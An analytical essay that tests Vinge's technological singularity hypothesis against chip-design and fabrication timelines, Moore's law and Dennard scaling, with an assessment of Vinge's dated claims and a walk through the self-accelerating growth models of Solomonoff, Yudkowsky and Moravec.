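# Testing Vinge's singularity hypothesis against the speed of chip design

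## Vinge's hypothesis and how a chip is made

The singularity hypothesis is the claim that technology will create greater-than-human intelligence, which will then drive progress much faster than before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave it its best-known form in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored in March of that year. He based much of his case on the steady improvement of computer hardware. Engineers use computers to design the next computers, so chip design is a natural place to test the hypothesis by checking when a project began, when its chips came into use, and how much better they were than the previous chips.

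### Vinge's argument

The argument runs in four steps.

1. Computer hardware has improved along a steady curve for decades and will keep doing so.
2. With enough hardware, people can create greater-than-human intelligence.
3. When that intelligence drives progress, progress becomes much more rapid.
4. The faster progress includes the making of still more intelligent machines, on a still shorter time scale.

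Vinge listed several routes to the second step: computers that "wake up", large networks that do the same, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. All but the biological route depend largely on better hardware, and he concluded from the hardware trend that the event would come within thirty years. He thought self-aware machines would also need software that would take many false starts to develop, so they would arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

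Vinge used an analogy to explain the speed-up. Natural selection tests a change by letting animals live or die with it, while humans can ask "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought a machine that ran such mental trials at far higher speed would be as far from humans as humans are from animals. The essay gives the least support for the final step, in which the process repeats. Vinge wrote that "there seems no reason why" progress would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities. He saw no obstacle there, but that doesn't demonstrate that the process would repeat. He named one possible obstacle elsewhere in the essay, where he wrote that hardware performance might level off if people failed to automate the increasingly complex work of design.

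The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) had already described the idea of a runaway in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". The term now means a runaway in which each generation of machines designs a better one.

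Vinge quoted Good's passage and thought it captured the essence of the matter. He added a cause that people could watch in advance, the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also claimed that each round of improvement takes less time than the one before, whereas Good's reasoning implies continued improvement without a timetable. Vinge's conclusion was darker, too. Good hoped for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it, but Vinge denied that such a machine would be humankind's tool at all. He chose the word "singularity" for a point past which existing models of the future stop working.

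The four steps are worth testing on chips because the first needs only the steady growth that human engineers had already kept up for decades, while the last needs growth to speed up. If machines do come to drive hardware progress, chip performance should at some point start improving faster than its past trend.

### From idea to tape-out

Good's premise is about design, but making a chip takes more than that. Firms such as AMD design chips, and factory companies called foundries, such as Taiwan's TSMC, manufacture them. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) divides the process from first idea to volume production into thirteen stages. (EDA, or electronic design automation, is the software engineers use to design and check chips.) The stages overlap, and a fault in a late stage often sends people back to an early one.

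Planners first specify what the chip is for, how fast it should be, how much power and silicon area it may use, what it may cost and when it must be ready. Architects then decide on the main blocks, such as processor cores, memories and the connections between them, and simulate many arrangements to see which performs best. Next, engineers write the register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the chip does at each tick of its clock. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the RTL in most large modern chips is custom work, and the rest consists of blocks that the firm reuses or licenses.

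Verification means checking before manufacture that the design does what it should. In simulation, engineers set rules for legal inputs, a tool generates millions of inputs within those rules, and software compares the design's outputs with those of a reference model. Formal tools prove mathematically that a property holds for every possible input, but they work only on limited parts of a chip. Neither method is sufficient alone. Students who follow the industrial sequence in *Bringing Chip Tapeout Into University Education* (2026) also run their designs on reprogrammable chips, where they learn that a chip can still fail as a whole after its parts pass simulation.

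Verification takes up much of a chip project's schedule. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 people on chip projects, found that it takes roughly half of project time. According to *FIXME* (2025), a paper on testing AI at verification, it takes as much as 70% of the front-end timeline, which covers the work before physical layout. Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70% of total project effort. Averaging these figures would be a mistake because the first is a share of calendar time, the second a share of only part of the calendar, and the third a share of labour.

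When the checks are complete, the team freezes the RTL and turns it into a physical layout. Software translates the code into logic gates, places millions of them on the chip's surface and routes the wires between them. Engineers then check that every signal arrives on time, that power reaches every part, and that the shapes meet the foundry's rules, which can fill more than a thousand pages. *VeriLoC* (2025), a paper on predicting design quality early, points out that one pass through the complete set of tools takes months even for a large team. The team then sends the finished layout to the foundry as a very large file. Engineers call this step tape-out because the file once travelled on reels of magnetic tape.

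Design time, the time from the start of a project to tape-out, is what AI tools could most directly shorten. *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, by the analyst firm Futurum, describes 18–24 months as fast for a leading AI accelerator, a chip specialised for the calculations AI models need. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that designs processors, says that bringing a leading-edge design to market takes 18–36 months, well over $400 million and a team of hundreds. Its successor, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), gives the same 18–36 months for reaching tape-out, which comes months before a chip reaches the market. Both papers present the range as common knowledge, so it is a rule of thumb and can't show whether design time has changed.

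### From tape-out to use

After tape-out, the foundry makes a set of masks, the stencils through which light prints each layer of the chip, and then takes silicon wafers through thousands of processing steps. Wong and colleagues give three to four months for fabrication in their outline of the stages, but 8–12 weeks from tape-out to first silicon in their fuller account. Paying for priority can save several weeks. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites industry figures from 2021 of about 12 weeks on average and 14–20 weeks for advanced processes. All of these estimates fall within 8–20 weeks.

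The first chips back from the factory are seldom sold. Engineers mount them on test boards, look for faults, and work around what they can in the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. They test reliability by running chips hot, typically for 72–168 hours, to expose early failures. Wang warns that checking whether the design works, screening each manufactured unit for defects, and qualifying the product for years of use are separate tasks, and that success at one is not evidence of success at another.

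A fault that firmware can't work around requires a respin, which means correcting the layout, making new masks for some or all layers, and manufacturing the chip again. This adds months. Respins are now normal. In Siemens EDA's companion article, *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents on custom-chip projects reported success with first silicon, down from 14.4% in 2024. The sample is weighted heavily towards processors and AI accelerators, which are hard to get right, but those are the chips that matter for Vinge's hypothesis.

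Once a version passes, the firm fits it to boards, qualifies the drivers and operating systems, and starts volume production. Production wafers take as many weeks to process as the test wafers did. The durations below are typical for an advanced chip. Adding them up would overstate the total time, because the design stages overlap.

| Stage | Typical duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
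| Specification and architecture | Quarters for architecture alone (Futurum) | Thinking, some computing |
| RTL | Quarters (Futurum) | Thinking |
| Verification | About half of project time (Siemens EDA); 9–18 months if the project takes 18–36 | Thinking and computing |
| Physical layout | Quarters (Futurum) | Computing and thinking |
| Tape-out | A single event | None |
| Fabrication of first silicon | 8–20 weeks (Wong and colleagues; Wang) | Physical processing |
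| Testing of first silicon | 3–7 days for burn-in; months more after a respin (Wong and colleagues) | Thinking and physical processing |
| Volume production | At least another 8–20 weeks before the first volume chips | Physical processing |

The hardware cycle is the time from the start of a project to working chips in use. If a design takes 18–36 months to reach tape-out, adding one factory pass for test chips and another for production chips brings the total to roughly 22–45 months, excluding testing, respins and installation. A firm can save some of that time by starting production wafers before the test results are in, but it may have to scrap them.

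Chip design also includes hours of computer simulation and layout, which a simple division into thinking and waiting leaves out. According to Wong and colleagues, a full set of tests on a complex chip can take thousands of processor core-hours per run. To go faster, teams load the design onto large arrays of reprogrammable chips, which run it about 1,000 times faster than software simulation does. Better computers thus shorten the design of the next ones without anyone becoming more intelligent. Faster computing also helps just after tape-out, when software adjusts the mask patterns to compensate for the way light bends. Wang cites a report by Nvidia, TSMC and the software firm Synopsys that they had sped up specific mask calculations by roughly 40–60 times. The speedup did not move wafers through the factory any faster.

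Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind like a human one that runs much faster. Such a mind could greatly shorten the thinking stages, but it would still have to wait for the wafers unless it found another way to make chips. A new manufacturing process also takes a long time to develop, as Intel's 18A did. According to Wong and colleagues, outside customers had an early version of its design kit (the files that describe a process to chip designers) in September 2022. The production-ready version came in July 2024, and Intel launched its first processors on 18A in January 2026, forty months after the early kit.

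### What Moore's law measures

Testing whether hardware progress has sped up requires a measure of it, usually Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip that minimized the cost per component had been doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to a doubling about every two years. His law tracks the number of components, or transistors in its modern form, subject to a condition about cost, and does not measure how fast the chip computes.

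Even the transistor count has become ambiguous, because a firm can raise the total per package by adding pieces of silicon without improving the transistors themselves. AMD's MI455X accelerator has 320 billion transistors, but Wong and colleagues note that they sit on 12 separate pieces of logic silicon in one package.

People also use the name "Moore's law" for the growth of computing speed. For decades smaller transistors were also faster, so the two meanings roughly matched until the mid-2000s, when processor clock rates stopped climbing but transistor counts kept rising. Others use it for price-performance, the amount of computing a dollar buys. This is closer to what matters for a feedback loop, since cheaper computing lets people run more simulations and more AI. But it also depends on prices, so a chip shortage can slow its growth even when the engineering is excellent.

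The loosest use covers the performance of AI chips. Makers usually quote the peak number of arithmetic operations per second, which they can raise by using less precise numbers or by building circuits for one kind of calculation. In *AI+HW 2035*, a ten-year roadmap for AI and hardware, Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) consider peak figures insufficient. They write that real systems often run at only 5–20% utilisation, and they would rather measure useful results per unit of energy.

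The choice matters because chip designers do not control all of these measures equally. Transistor density depends mainly on the process node (the generation of manufacturing technology), which a design team cannot change by working faster. But a better architecture, with a better arrangement of memory and arithmetic, can raise AI performance on the same node. So AI that shortens chip design might speed up the growth of AI-chip performance without speeding up Moore's law as Moore meant it. Considerable acceleration would then appear in the timing of AI workloads but not in transistor counts.

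### The question

Chen and colleagues describe the feedback loop that the hypothesis would require, in which AI systems design the hardware that accelerates future AI systems. They observe that AI currently changes over months and hardware over years. Halving design time is no longer only a thought experiment. Roach (2026) reports in *'This is how AI should be used'* that OpenAI developed its Jalapeño chip in half the typical time. But a chip that reaches tape-out sooner still has to be manufactured, and it may be no better than the chip a slower team would have designed. Even a real gain could happen only once if the new chips did not help shorten the next project further.

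If AI doubles the speed of chip design, do performance gains arrive twice as fast, and does the gain then repeat?

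## Separating Vinge's testable claims from the rest

A claim is testable if someone can describe in advance an observation that would count against it. Vinge's claims about the singularity, from the 1993 essay to a 2010 talk, vary in how well they meet that standard. Some include a date or a measurable quantity. Others are conditional, and nobody can check them until the condition is met. A few are consistent with any outcome, so they are not testable.

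Vinge deliberately used several scenarios. At the USENIX computing conference in April, Vinge (2005) warned programmers not to trust trend extrapolations or any "single grand projection". He recommended writing several credible scenarios and watching for symptoms of each. That is sensible planning, but a forecaster with enough scenarios can't be wrong. A symptom is a useful test only if we would expect it under one scenario and not the others.

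| Claim | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence arrives between 2005 and 2030 | Dated | Its absence at the end of 2030 |
| Without a singularity, hardware levels off in the early 2000s | Dated and conditional | Decades more growth and still no singularity |
| The most powerful software comes to look biological by about 2008–2013 | Dated | Hand-written, predictable programs still ahead after 2013 |
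| Machines take over ever higher jobs | Measurable, no date | Better machines, with skilled work unchanged |
| Ideas spread ever faster | Measurable in principle, no date | A slowdown in some agreed measure |
| Progress speeds up once superhuman intelligence drives it | Conditional | Superhuman machines in charge of research and no change of pace |
| The transition takes hours, or else decades | Covers nearly every case | Almost nothing |
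| People cannot foresee what follows | No usable test | Nothing observable beforehand |

### Three claims under one word

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea; thirteen did, and Vinge replied. One of them, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, noted that people used "singularity" to mean at least three things, which he called Verticality (technological change becomes extremely fast), Superintelligence (someone creates an intellect greater than any human's) and Unpredictability (people can know almost nothing about what comes afterwards). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but one could fail without the others. If change became very fast and superintelligence arrived, but people could still foresee a good deal, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that Vinge had been wrong about its nature. Bostrom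 thought the choice was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people did not misunderstand one another.

Verticality is the one claim of Vinge's that chip data can test. In his 1998 replies, he reduced his thesis to two other points, that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Neither point is about speed. He called Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of superintelligence and inferred it mostly by analogy with the past. He also denied that anything would become infinite, so finite growth is not evidence against him.

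The economist Hanson thought the whole point of Vinge's claim was speed. In a 1998 post, *Singularity*, he wrote that most people accept that such a transformation is possible over a billion years, but Vinge expected it within a few years. Hanson looked for a version of the claim that people could check immediately. He took Vinge to mean that progress speeds up with the speed of the processors involved, and objected that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much change in the rate of progress. Finney (1998) replied on the same email list that computers might have to pass a threshold before they made a difference, because their total power was still small compared with that of human brains. He may have been right, but nobody has located the threshold, so his reply is compatible with any lack of acceleration.

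When Vinge joined the exchange and repeated his two points, Hanson gave up and concluded that Vinge's opinions about dates and speed "are not part of his concept" of a singularity. That is a fair reading of the 1998 replies. In the 1993 essay, however, Vinge does claim that progress will be "much more rapid", which a hardware test addresses. If the test contradicted that claim, both of his 1998 points could still be true.

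Unpredictability is a poor candidate for testing. Bostrom noted that it is a strong claim, because it means that people not only lack the knowledge needed for prediction now but could never have it. He believed it was false, and expected, for example, that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere and that its makers' values would strongly influence what it did. But nobody can check those forecasts before the event either. More fundamentally, a test compares what happens with what a hypothesis leads people to expect, and Unpredictability leads them to expect nothing in particular. Failed forecasts would fit it, but forecasts fail in ordinary times too. A successful forecast would hardly refute it, because its defenders could reply that the forecaster had picked an easy question. Vinge softened the claim in his replies. His intuition still favoured the strong version,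 but he found a more "level-headed" view like Hanson's increasingly plausible.

### The levelling-off that Vinge expected

The 1993 essay contains a much better test, in a passage where Vinge imagined how he might be wrong. He began with a 1992 workshop at the computer firm Thinking Machines, whose participants disagreed about how much computing power a brain has. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that machines would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than generally believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion.

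The difference shifts the timetable by decades. A factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, so at one doubling every two years computers would have caught up around 2012. A factor of ten billion is about 33 doublings, which would take until about 2058. Vinge doubted that hardware could keep improving for that long unaided. If the pessimists were right, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds were sound, he thought there might never be a singularity. In that case, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because of "our inability to automate the complexity of the design work".

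Vinge reasoned that each generation of chips is more complicated than the last, so people need more automated help to design it. If that automation stopped improving, hardware performance would level off. He thus made a claim about chip design itself, with a date, a measure and a cause. Testing it means checking whether performance levelled off and, if so, whether limits in design automation were the reason.

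The test has a logical weakness. If a world without a singularity always produced a levelling-off, continued hardware growth would prove that a singularity was coming. But growth might continue for decades and then stop for some other reason. Vinge introduced the passage with "might", and a levelling-off makes more sense as a likely symptom of a world without a singularity than as a necessary consequence.

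### Why clock speeds stalled

Processor clock speeds did level off, at nearly the time Vinge gave. Intel launched its first Pentium processor in March 1993, the month of his talk, with a top clock rate of 66 MHz. By November 2004 the Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz, nearly sixty times as fast. Intel had cancelled a planned 4 GHz version the month before. Twenty years later Intel's fastest desktop processor reached 6.2 GHz, a gain of only about 60%.

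Chipmakers began putting several processor cores on one chip. Crooked Timber's *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005) attributed the change to diminishing returns from "trying to make one core do more and more", and took it as an early sign that Moore's law would slow and eventually stop. The post added that some computing tasks are hard to divide, so extra cores do little to speed them up.

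Heat was the main cause of the stall. The power a transistor uses in switching is roughly proportional to *CV²f*, where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), *V* the voltage and *f* the clock rate. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out that when engineers shrink every dimension by a factor *k*, capacitance and voltage both fall by *k*, and the clock can run *k* times faster. Each transistor then uses 1/*k*² as much power, and *k*² times as many fit into the same area, so the chip gets no hotter. For three decades this scaling let engineers raise clock rates with little extra heat.

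The arrangement depended on lowering the voltage. By the early 2000s engineers could not lower it much further, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak current even when they are off, and the leakage grows exponentially as that voltage falls. With the voltage fixed, a shrunken transistor running *k* times faster uses as much power as the old one, so the power per unit of area rises by a factor of *k*². Since *k* was typically 1.4, power per unit of area would about double with each generation, and no affordable fan could keep up with that for long.

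Enthusiasts got Pentium 4 chips to run at more than 5 GHz by cooling them with liquid nitrogen. They hadn't changed the design, so design complexity can't have been what held the ordinary chips below 4 GHz.

Transistor counts support the same conclusion. A shortage of design capacity should have limited them, because more transistors usually mean more to design and check. Yet Nvidia's GeForce 6800 graphics chip had 222 million transistors in 2004 and its H100 AI chip had 80 billion in 2022, a doubling about every 2.1 years. The H100 is also nearly three times as large, so density grew more slowly. Parallel performance kept growing too. The fastest supercomputer passed a trillion operations per second around the start of 1997, a quadrillion in 2008 and a quintillion in 2022. The first thousandfold gain took a little over eleven years and the second took fourteen, a modest slowdown, though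 the machines also grew larger and used more electricity.

Design complexity did play some part. By an industry rule of thumb, a core's performance rises with the square root of its transistor count. Doubling the transistors in one core gives about 1.4 times the performance, while two copies of the old core can give up to twice the performance on work that can be split between them. Copying a core is also much easier than designing a better one. In his April 2005 talk, Vinge expected simple, large structures such as memory and signal-processing circuits to keep improving after other hardware levelled off. AI accelerators also consist largely of repeated arithmetic units, so their growth is weaker evidence of success in automating design than the same growth in irregular chips would be.

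Even with that allowance, Vinge's sign of failure did not appear. One measure of performance stalled, mainly for a reason he had not given, while others kept growing for two more decades. Engineers handled the extra complexity with ordinary design software, reused blocks and larger teams, without a machine of human intelligence. This removes one reason to doubt that the singularity will happen, but it also weakens one reason to expect it, because hardware growth did not need anything close to machine minds and so isn't evidence that they are near. Vinge's last step also requires growth to accelerate, and this growth was steady or slowing slightly.

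### Later signs of failure

Vinge later changed his mind about the most likely obstacle. In *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), a reprint of the essay with notes from 2003, he called software the strongest argument against his view, because people might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never manage to organise it. He half-jokingly proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Each doubling of hardware effectiveness would then add a fixed amount to what software can do, so exponential growth in chips would bring only linear progress in software. This could be a serious obstacle, but Vinge never defined effectiveness, and he had admitted in his 1998 replies that the law as stated was "a bungle" for that reason.

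In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) turned the software problem into a sequence of observable events. In this scenario, large software projects fail ever more spectacularly. Customers lose interest in faster hardware that nobody can exploit, and manufacturers slow the pace of improvement. Moore's law then fails even though no physical barrier is evident. Eventually materials research stagnates too, partly because scientists no longer get better computers. Vinge (2005) had already listed demand that lagged behind Moore's law as a symptom.

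The 2007 account attributes a halt in hardware progress to a lack of demand, rather than to the inability to design better hardware, as in the 1993 account. This makes the 2007 version easy to check, and by December 2026 demand had grown instead. AI developers had found a use for nearly all the computing power they could get, and demand for their chips had exceeded supply for years. Where transistor shrinking has slowed, the reasons are physical limits and rising costs.

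### The other claims in December 2026

In his best-known forecast, Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". Just before that, he had predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, that is, by March 2023. The thirty-year prediction failed, because no AI system of early 2023 was more intelligent than people in general. The 2005 to 2030 window has four years left. Vinge repeated it in his 2003 notes and again in *Signs of the Singularity*, where he made an exception for catastrophes. That essay appeared in the IEEE Spectrum special report that Zorpette and Horgan (2008) introduced in *The Singularity*. Vinge (2010) still stood by the dates and thought hardware was on schedule.

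Vinge's definition of the event changed. The essay required greater-than-human intelligence, while his talks of 2007 and 2010 described creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". The AI systems of December 2026 outdo human experts at some difficult tasks but fail at others that people manage, so they don't meet the later definition. Whether they meet the earlier one depends on how much weight a judge gives to each kind of task, which Vinge didn't specify. Anyone who wants to score the forecast fairly in 2030 should choose a definition now.

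Vinge's forecast about method was more accurate. In his 1998 replies, he proposed watching for a move from predictable, engineered programs towards biological approaches, and suggested that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be easiest to describe in animal terms. Neural networks, which engineers train instead of writing line by line, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012, within that period. They took most of another decade to become the most capable general systems, so Vinge was right about the direction of change but expected it too early. He had also called this change "a powerful clue" that the singularity was coming. His success in forecasting it gives that claim some support, though trained networks could easily exist without a runaway.

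The claim that machines would take over increasingly high-level jobs has also held up well. Vinge's examples in 1993 were symbolic mathematics programs and computer-aided design, which spared people low-level drudgery. AI agents now write software, and Design Conductor can design a processor. But he expected the process to end in "true" technological unemployment, and in 1998 he specified that this unemployment would have to persist, with workers unable simply to move to other sectors. By December 2026 the evidence on jobs was mixed and no country had unemployment of that kind. He also expected the best research organisations to stop suffering crippling shortages of scientists and engineers, a symptom closer to chip design. A chip firm could check this against its own hiring and the number of engineers on each project.

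It is harder to judge whether ideas are spreading faster. Vinge wrote that his wilder ideas had once taken decades to enter the culture and now seemed to take about eighteen months, though he allowed that he might just be losing his imagination. The reprint omits the eighteen-month figure. New products do spread fast, and ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users within three years, but adopting a product is different from accepting an idea. The internet would also speed up both whether or not a singularity was coming.

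Vinge's statements about the length of the transition range even more widely. In the essay, he asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the singularity arrived, and answered that humanity would already be in a new era. His notes of 2003 distinguished a hard takeoff, lasting a few hundred hours, from a soft takeoff, lasting decades or perhaps more than a century. In September 2005 he put the hard version at perhaps less than 100 hours. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quoted a passage from the 2008 essay in which one successful experiment transforms the world "in just a matter of hours". In the 1998 email exchange with Finney and others, however, he ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome, followed by no singularity at all because software would prove unmanageable.

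Of these claims, only the hard takeoff could clearly fail, and only after superhuman intelligence exists. If the AI progress of the 2020s is already the transition, the hard version is wrong, because the transition has lasted years. If the transition has not started, we can't yet tell whether the hard version is right. Vinge added in September 2005 that a hard takeoff might come "without obvious precursors", so a lack of warning signs does not count against it.

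Chip data have little bearing on a hard takeoff. Fabrication alone takes 8–20 weeks, or roughly 1,300 to 3,400 hours, so a hard takeoff would be over before one new wafer left the factory and would have to run on existing chips. Measurements of successive hardware generations can therefore test only a slower transition, one long enough for new chips to be made and used.

### A premise without a timetable

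Vinge gave no numbers for such a slower transition. He wrote of "a still-shorter time scale" but did not state how long the first round of improvement would take, how much shorter the next would be, or what measure of performance should improve. None of his texts contains a doubling schedule for chip design. Other writers supplied time scales. In the introduction to the 2008 special report, Zorpette described machines that produce smarter machines in "weeks or days rather than decades or years". Others combined Vinge's premise with Moore's law to produce the best-known arithmetic, in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before.

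If chips do not follow that series, this is evidence first against the assumptions those writers added. Vinge's own claim is harder to refute, because hardware would have to improve no faster than before even with superhuman machines directing the research.

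## Deriving what self-accelerating hardware progress would look like

The idea that computing might improve on an ever shorter schedule is older than Vinge's essay. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen to the cost of computing once machines could do the work of computer scientists. He estimated that the cost of a given amount of computing was halving every four years, and assumed that the pace depended on how many people worked on it. Once artificial computer scientists were as numerous as human ones, the cost would halve in two years. Cheaper computing would then make it possible to run more artificial computer scientists, who would cut the cost faster still.

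Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a simpler version in 1996, in a web essay and in an email that Hanson (1996) answered. He wrote that computer power doubles every two "subjective" years, meaning two years of work as the researchers experience it. If the researchers are programs that run on the chips they improve, the first doubling takes them two calendar years. They then think twice as fast on the new chips, so the second doubling takes one year and the third takes six months.

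### A series that ends at year 4

Added together, the first *n* doublings take

2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4(1 − 2⁻ⁿ) years.

Each doubling uses half of the time left before year 4. Ten doublings make the chips about a thousand times faster and leave 34 hours. Twenty make them about a million times faster and leave two minutes, and the researchers would have to design, manufacture and install the next generation in one minute. The chips would pass any finite speed before year 4. This is singular growth, meaning growth that would pass every finite level before some fixed date.

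The doubling times don't have to halve for the series to end in finite time. If each doubling takes a fixed fraction *q* of the time of the one before, and the first takes *T* years, the whole series takes *T*/(1 − *q*) years. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before, the series ends at year 20. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) analyses a recent series of this kind for AI software, in which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. That series ends after about 19 months.

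Solomonoff's equations also reach infinity, at a date that depends on spending. He calculated that this would take 4.62 years if, at starting prices, the yearly budget could buy as much artificial research capacity as the whole human community had. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51. Cutting spending a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long. He didn't believe in the infinity, which he took as a sign that the equations break down near that point, but he thought the research community would very likely grow a hundredfold within about eleven years.

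In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers called this argument the "speed explosion" and distinguished it from Good's intelligence explosion. In principle, chips could keep getting faster without the programs on them getting any smarter, or programs could keep getting smarter on chips of constant speed. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out infinite speed, but thought both processes might go far beyond human capacity before reaching physical limits.

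For chips to follow the 2, 1, ½ series, all of the following would have to be true.

1. AI does all the research. Any human whose decision the project must wait for still works at the old pace.
2. A chip that is twice as fast gives twice as much research per year. Since about 2004 chips have improved mainly by doing more things in parallel, which lets a firm run more artificial engineers but doesn't make each one think faster, and twice as many engineers seldom finish in half the time.
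3. Each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last, although past doublings needed growing numbers of people and growing budgets.
4. Every other part of the hardware cycle speeds up as much as the thinking does, including fabrication, testing and the construction of new factories.
5. The new chips reach the researchers at once and in sufficient numbers, and somebody pays for them.
6. There is always another doubling to find. Solomonoff pointed out that past progress had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and that for technologies nobody had yet discovered "we only have a faith".

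In 1996, Hanson replied to Yudkowsky that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument that computer power doubles every two subjective years. Yudkowsky (1998) largely conceded the point in an email with the subject line *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*. He had meant the series of doublings to illustrate positive feedback and did not consider it a plausible scenario, because nothing justified continuing it for ever or giving AIs exactly the abilities of human researchers. But he also called it pessimistic, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed.

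The fourth assumption fails first. The fifth doubling in the series takes an eighth of a year, or six and a half weeks, but the lowest estimate for fabrication alone is eight weeks. Even if everything else went perfectly, chips made with today's methods could follow the series for only four doublings. That would still be a remarkable sixteenfold increase in performance in under four years, and the fabrication limit doesn't rule it out.

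### Moravec's equations

The series assumes that AI researchers take over completely on a particular day. Hans Moravec worked out what happens if they take over gradually. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used two quantities, the world's knowledge *W* and the speed of computers *V*, and assumed that

*V* = exp(*W*).

Each fixed addition to knowledge then multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor. He was thinking of independent inventions, whose gains multiply. If a better algorithm halves the work, a better processor layout doubles what the same number of gates can do, and a new kind of circuit doubles the number of gates in a given space, the computer becomes eight times as fast.

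Moravec chose units that remove all the constants. One unit of time is the time human researchers alone take to make computers *e* (about 2.7) times faster, which is 2.9 years if speed doubles every two years.

He started with a constant number of humans working at a steady pace, so knowledge grows at a constant rate and d*W*/d*t* = 1. Then *W* = *t* and *V* = exp(*t*), which is ordinary Moore's law in its loose sense of exponentially growing speed.

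If computers do all the research, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, so d*W*/d*t* = *V* = exp(*W*). Solving this gives *V* = −1/*t*, where *t* is negative and rises to zero. Speed doubles each time the remaining time halves. From four years before *t* = 0, the doublings take two years, one year, six months and so on, so Yudkowsky's series gives points on this curve.

Moravec thought the most realistic case was one in which humans keep working at their steady pace and computers add to it. Then d*W*/d*t* = 1 + *V*, and the solution is

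*V* = 1/(exp(−*t*) − 1).

Long before the singularity, *V* is tiny, so the 1 dominates and speed grows just as it would under human effort alone. When *V* reaches 1, computers contribute as much as humans do, so speed grows twice as fast as it used to. The table below converts the solution to years, assuming human effort alone would double computer speed every two years.

| Years before the singularity | Computers' contribution, as a share of the humans' | Doubling time at that moment |
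|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 2.00 years |
| 10 | 3% | 1.94 years |
| 6 | 14% | 1.75 years |
| 4 | 33% | 1.50 years |
| 2 | 100% | 1.00 year |
| 1 | 241% | 0.59 years |

Ten years before the end, the doubling time is only about three weeks shorter than it was at the start. That change is too small to detect in real chip data. For Nvidia's chips from 2004 to 2022, just counting transistors per unit of area instead of per chip lengthens the doubling time by about five months. The change might not be obvious until doublings take a year and a half, when only four years remain.

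Steady past growth is consistent with future acceleration but isn't evidence for it, because plain exponential growth fits the same data equally well with fewer assumptions. In this model, the computers' contribution to research is a better early sign, because it rises from 3% to 33% of the humans' contribution while the doubling time falls by less than a quarter. A chip firm could try to estimate that contribution by checking how much longer its projects would take without AI.

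### How easily a singularity appears in the equations

Moravec called *V* = exp(*W*) "surely too optimistic" because new inventions often replace old ones instead of multiplying their effect, and because searching through a growing body of knowledge takes more and more computing. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised at how little they changed the result. The singularity remained with *V* = exp(√*W*) and even with *V* = *W*², which he justified by supposing that the speed of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Growth became exponential only when he weakened the link to *V* = *W*.

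In a later note, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaced these cases with a single equation for a quantity *x* that feeds its own growth:

d*x*/d*t* = *x*^((*n*+1)/*n*), starting from *x* = 1.

The solution is *x* = (*n*/(*n* − *t*))ⁿ, which goes to infinity at *t* = *n*. An exponent of 2 (*n* = 1) gives a singularity after one unit of time, an exponent of 1.1 after ten units, and an exponent of 1.01 after a hundred. As the exponent approaches 1, the solution approaches exp(*t*), which has no singularity. Any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, though it may be centuries away.

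These curves are hard to tell apart early on. With an exponent of 1.01 and the same initial doubling time of two years, the quantity grows about 145-fold in fourteen years, against 128-fold for a pure exponential. A different measure of chip performance could easily produce that 13% difference, even though the first curve reaches a singularity some 289 years after the start and the exponential never does.

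Growth can be faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. Moravec found that d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 + log *x*) gives *x* = exp(exp(*t*) − 1), a double exponential, in which the exponent grows exponentially. The growth rate rises without limit, but *x* is finite at every time. If the bracket is squared, *x* becomes infinite at a finite time. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred the version without a singularity, and argued that the value of a network to each user grows only with the logarithm of its size.

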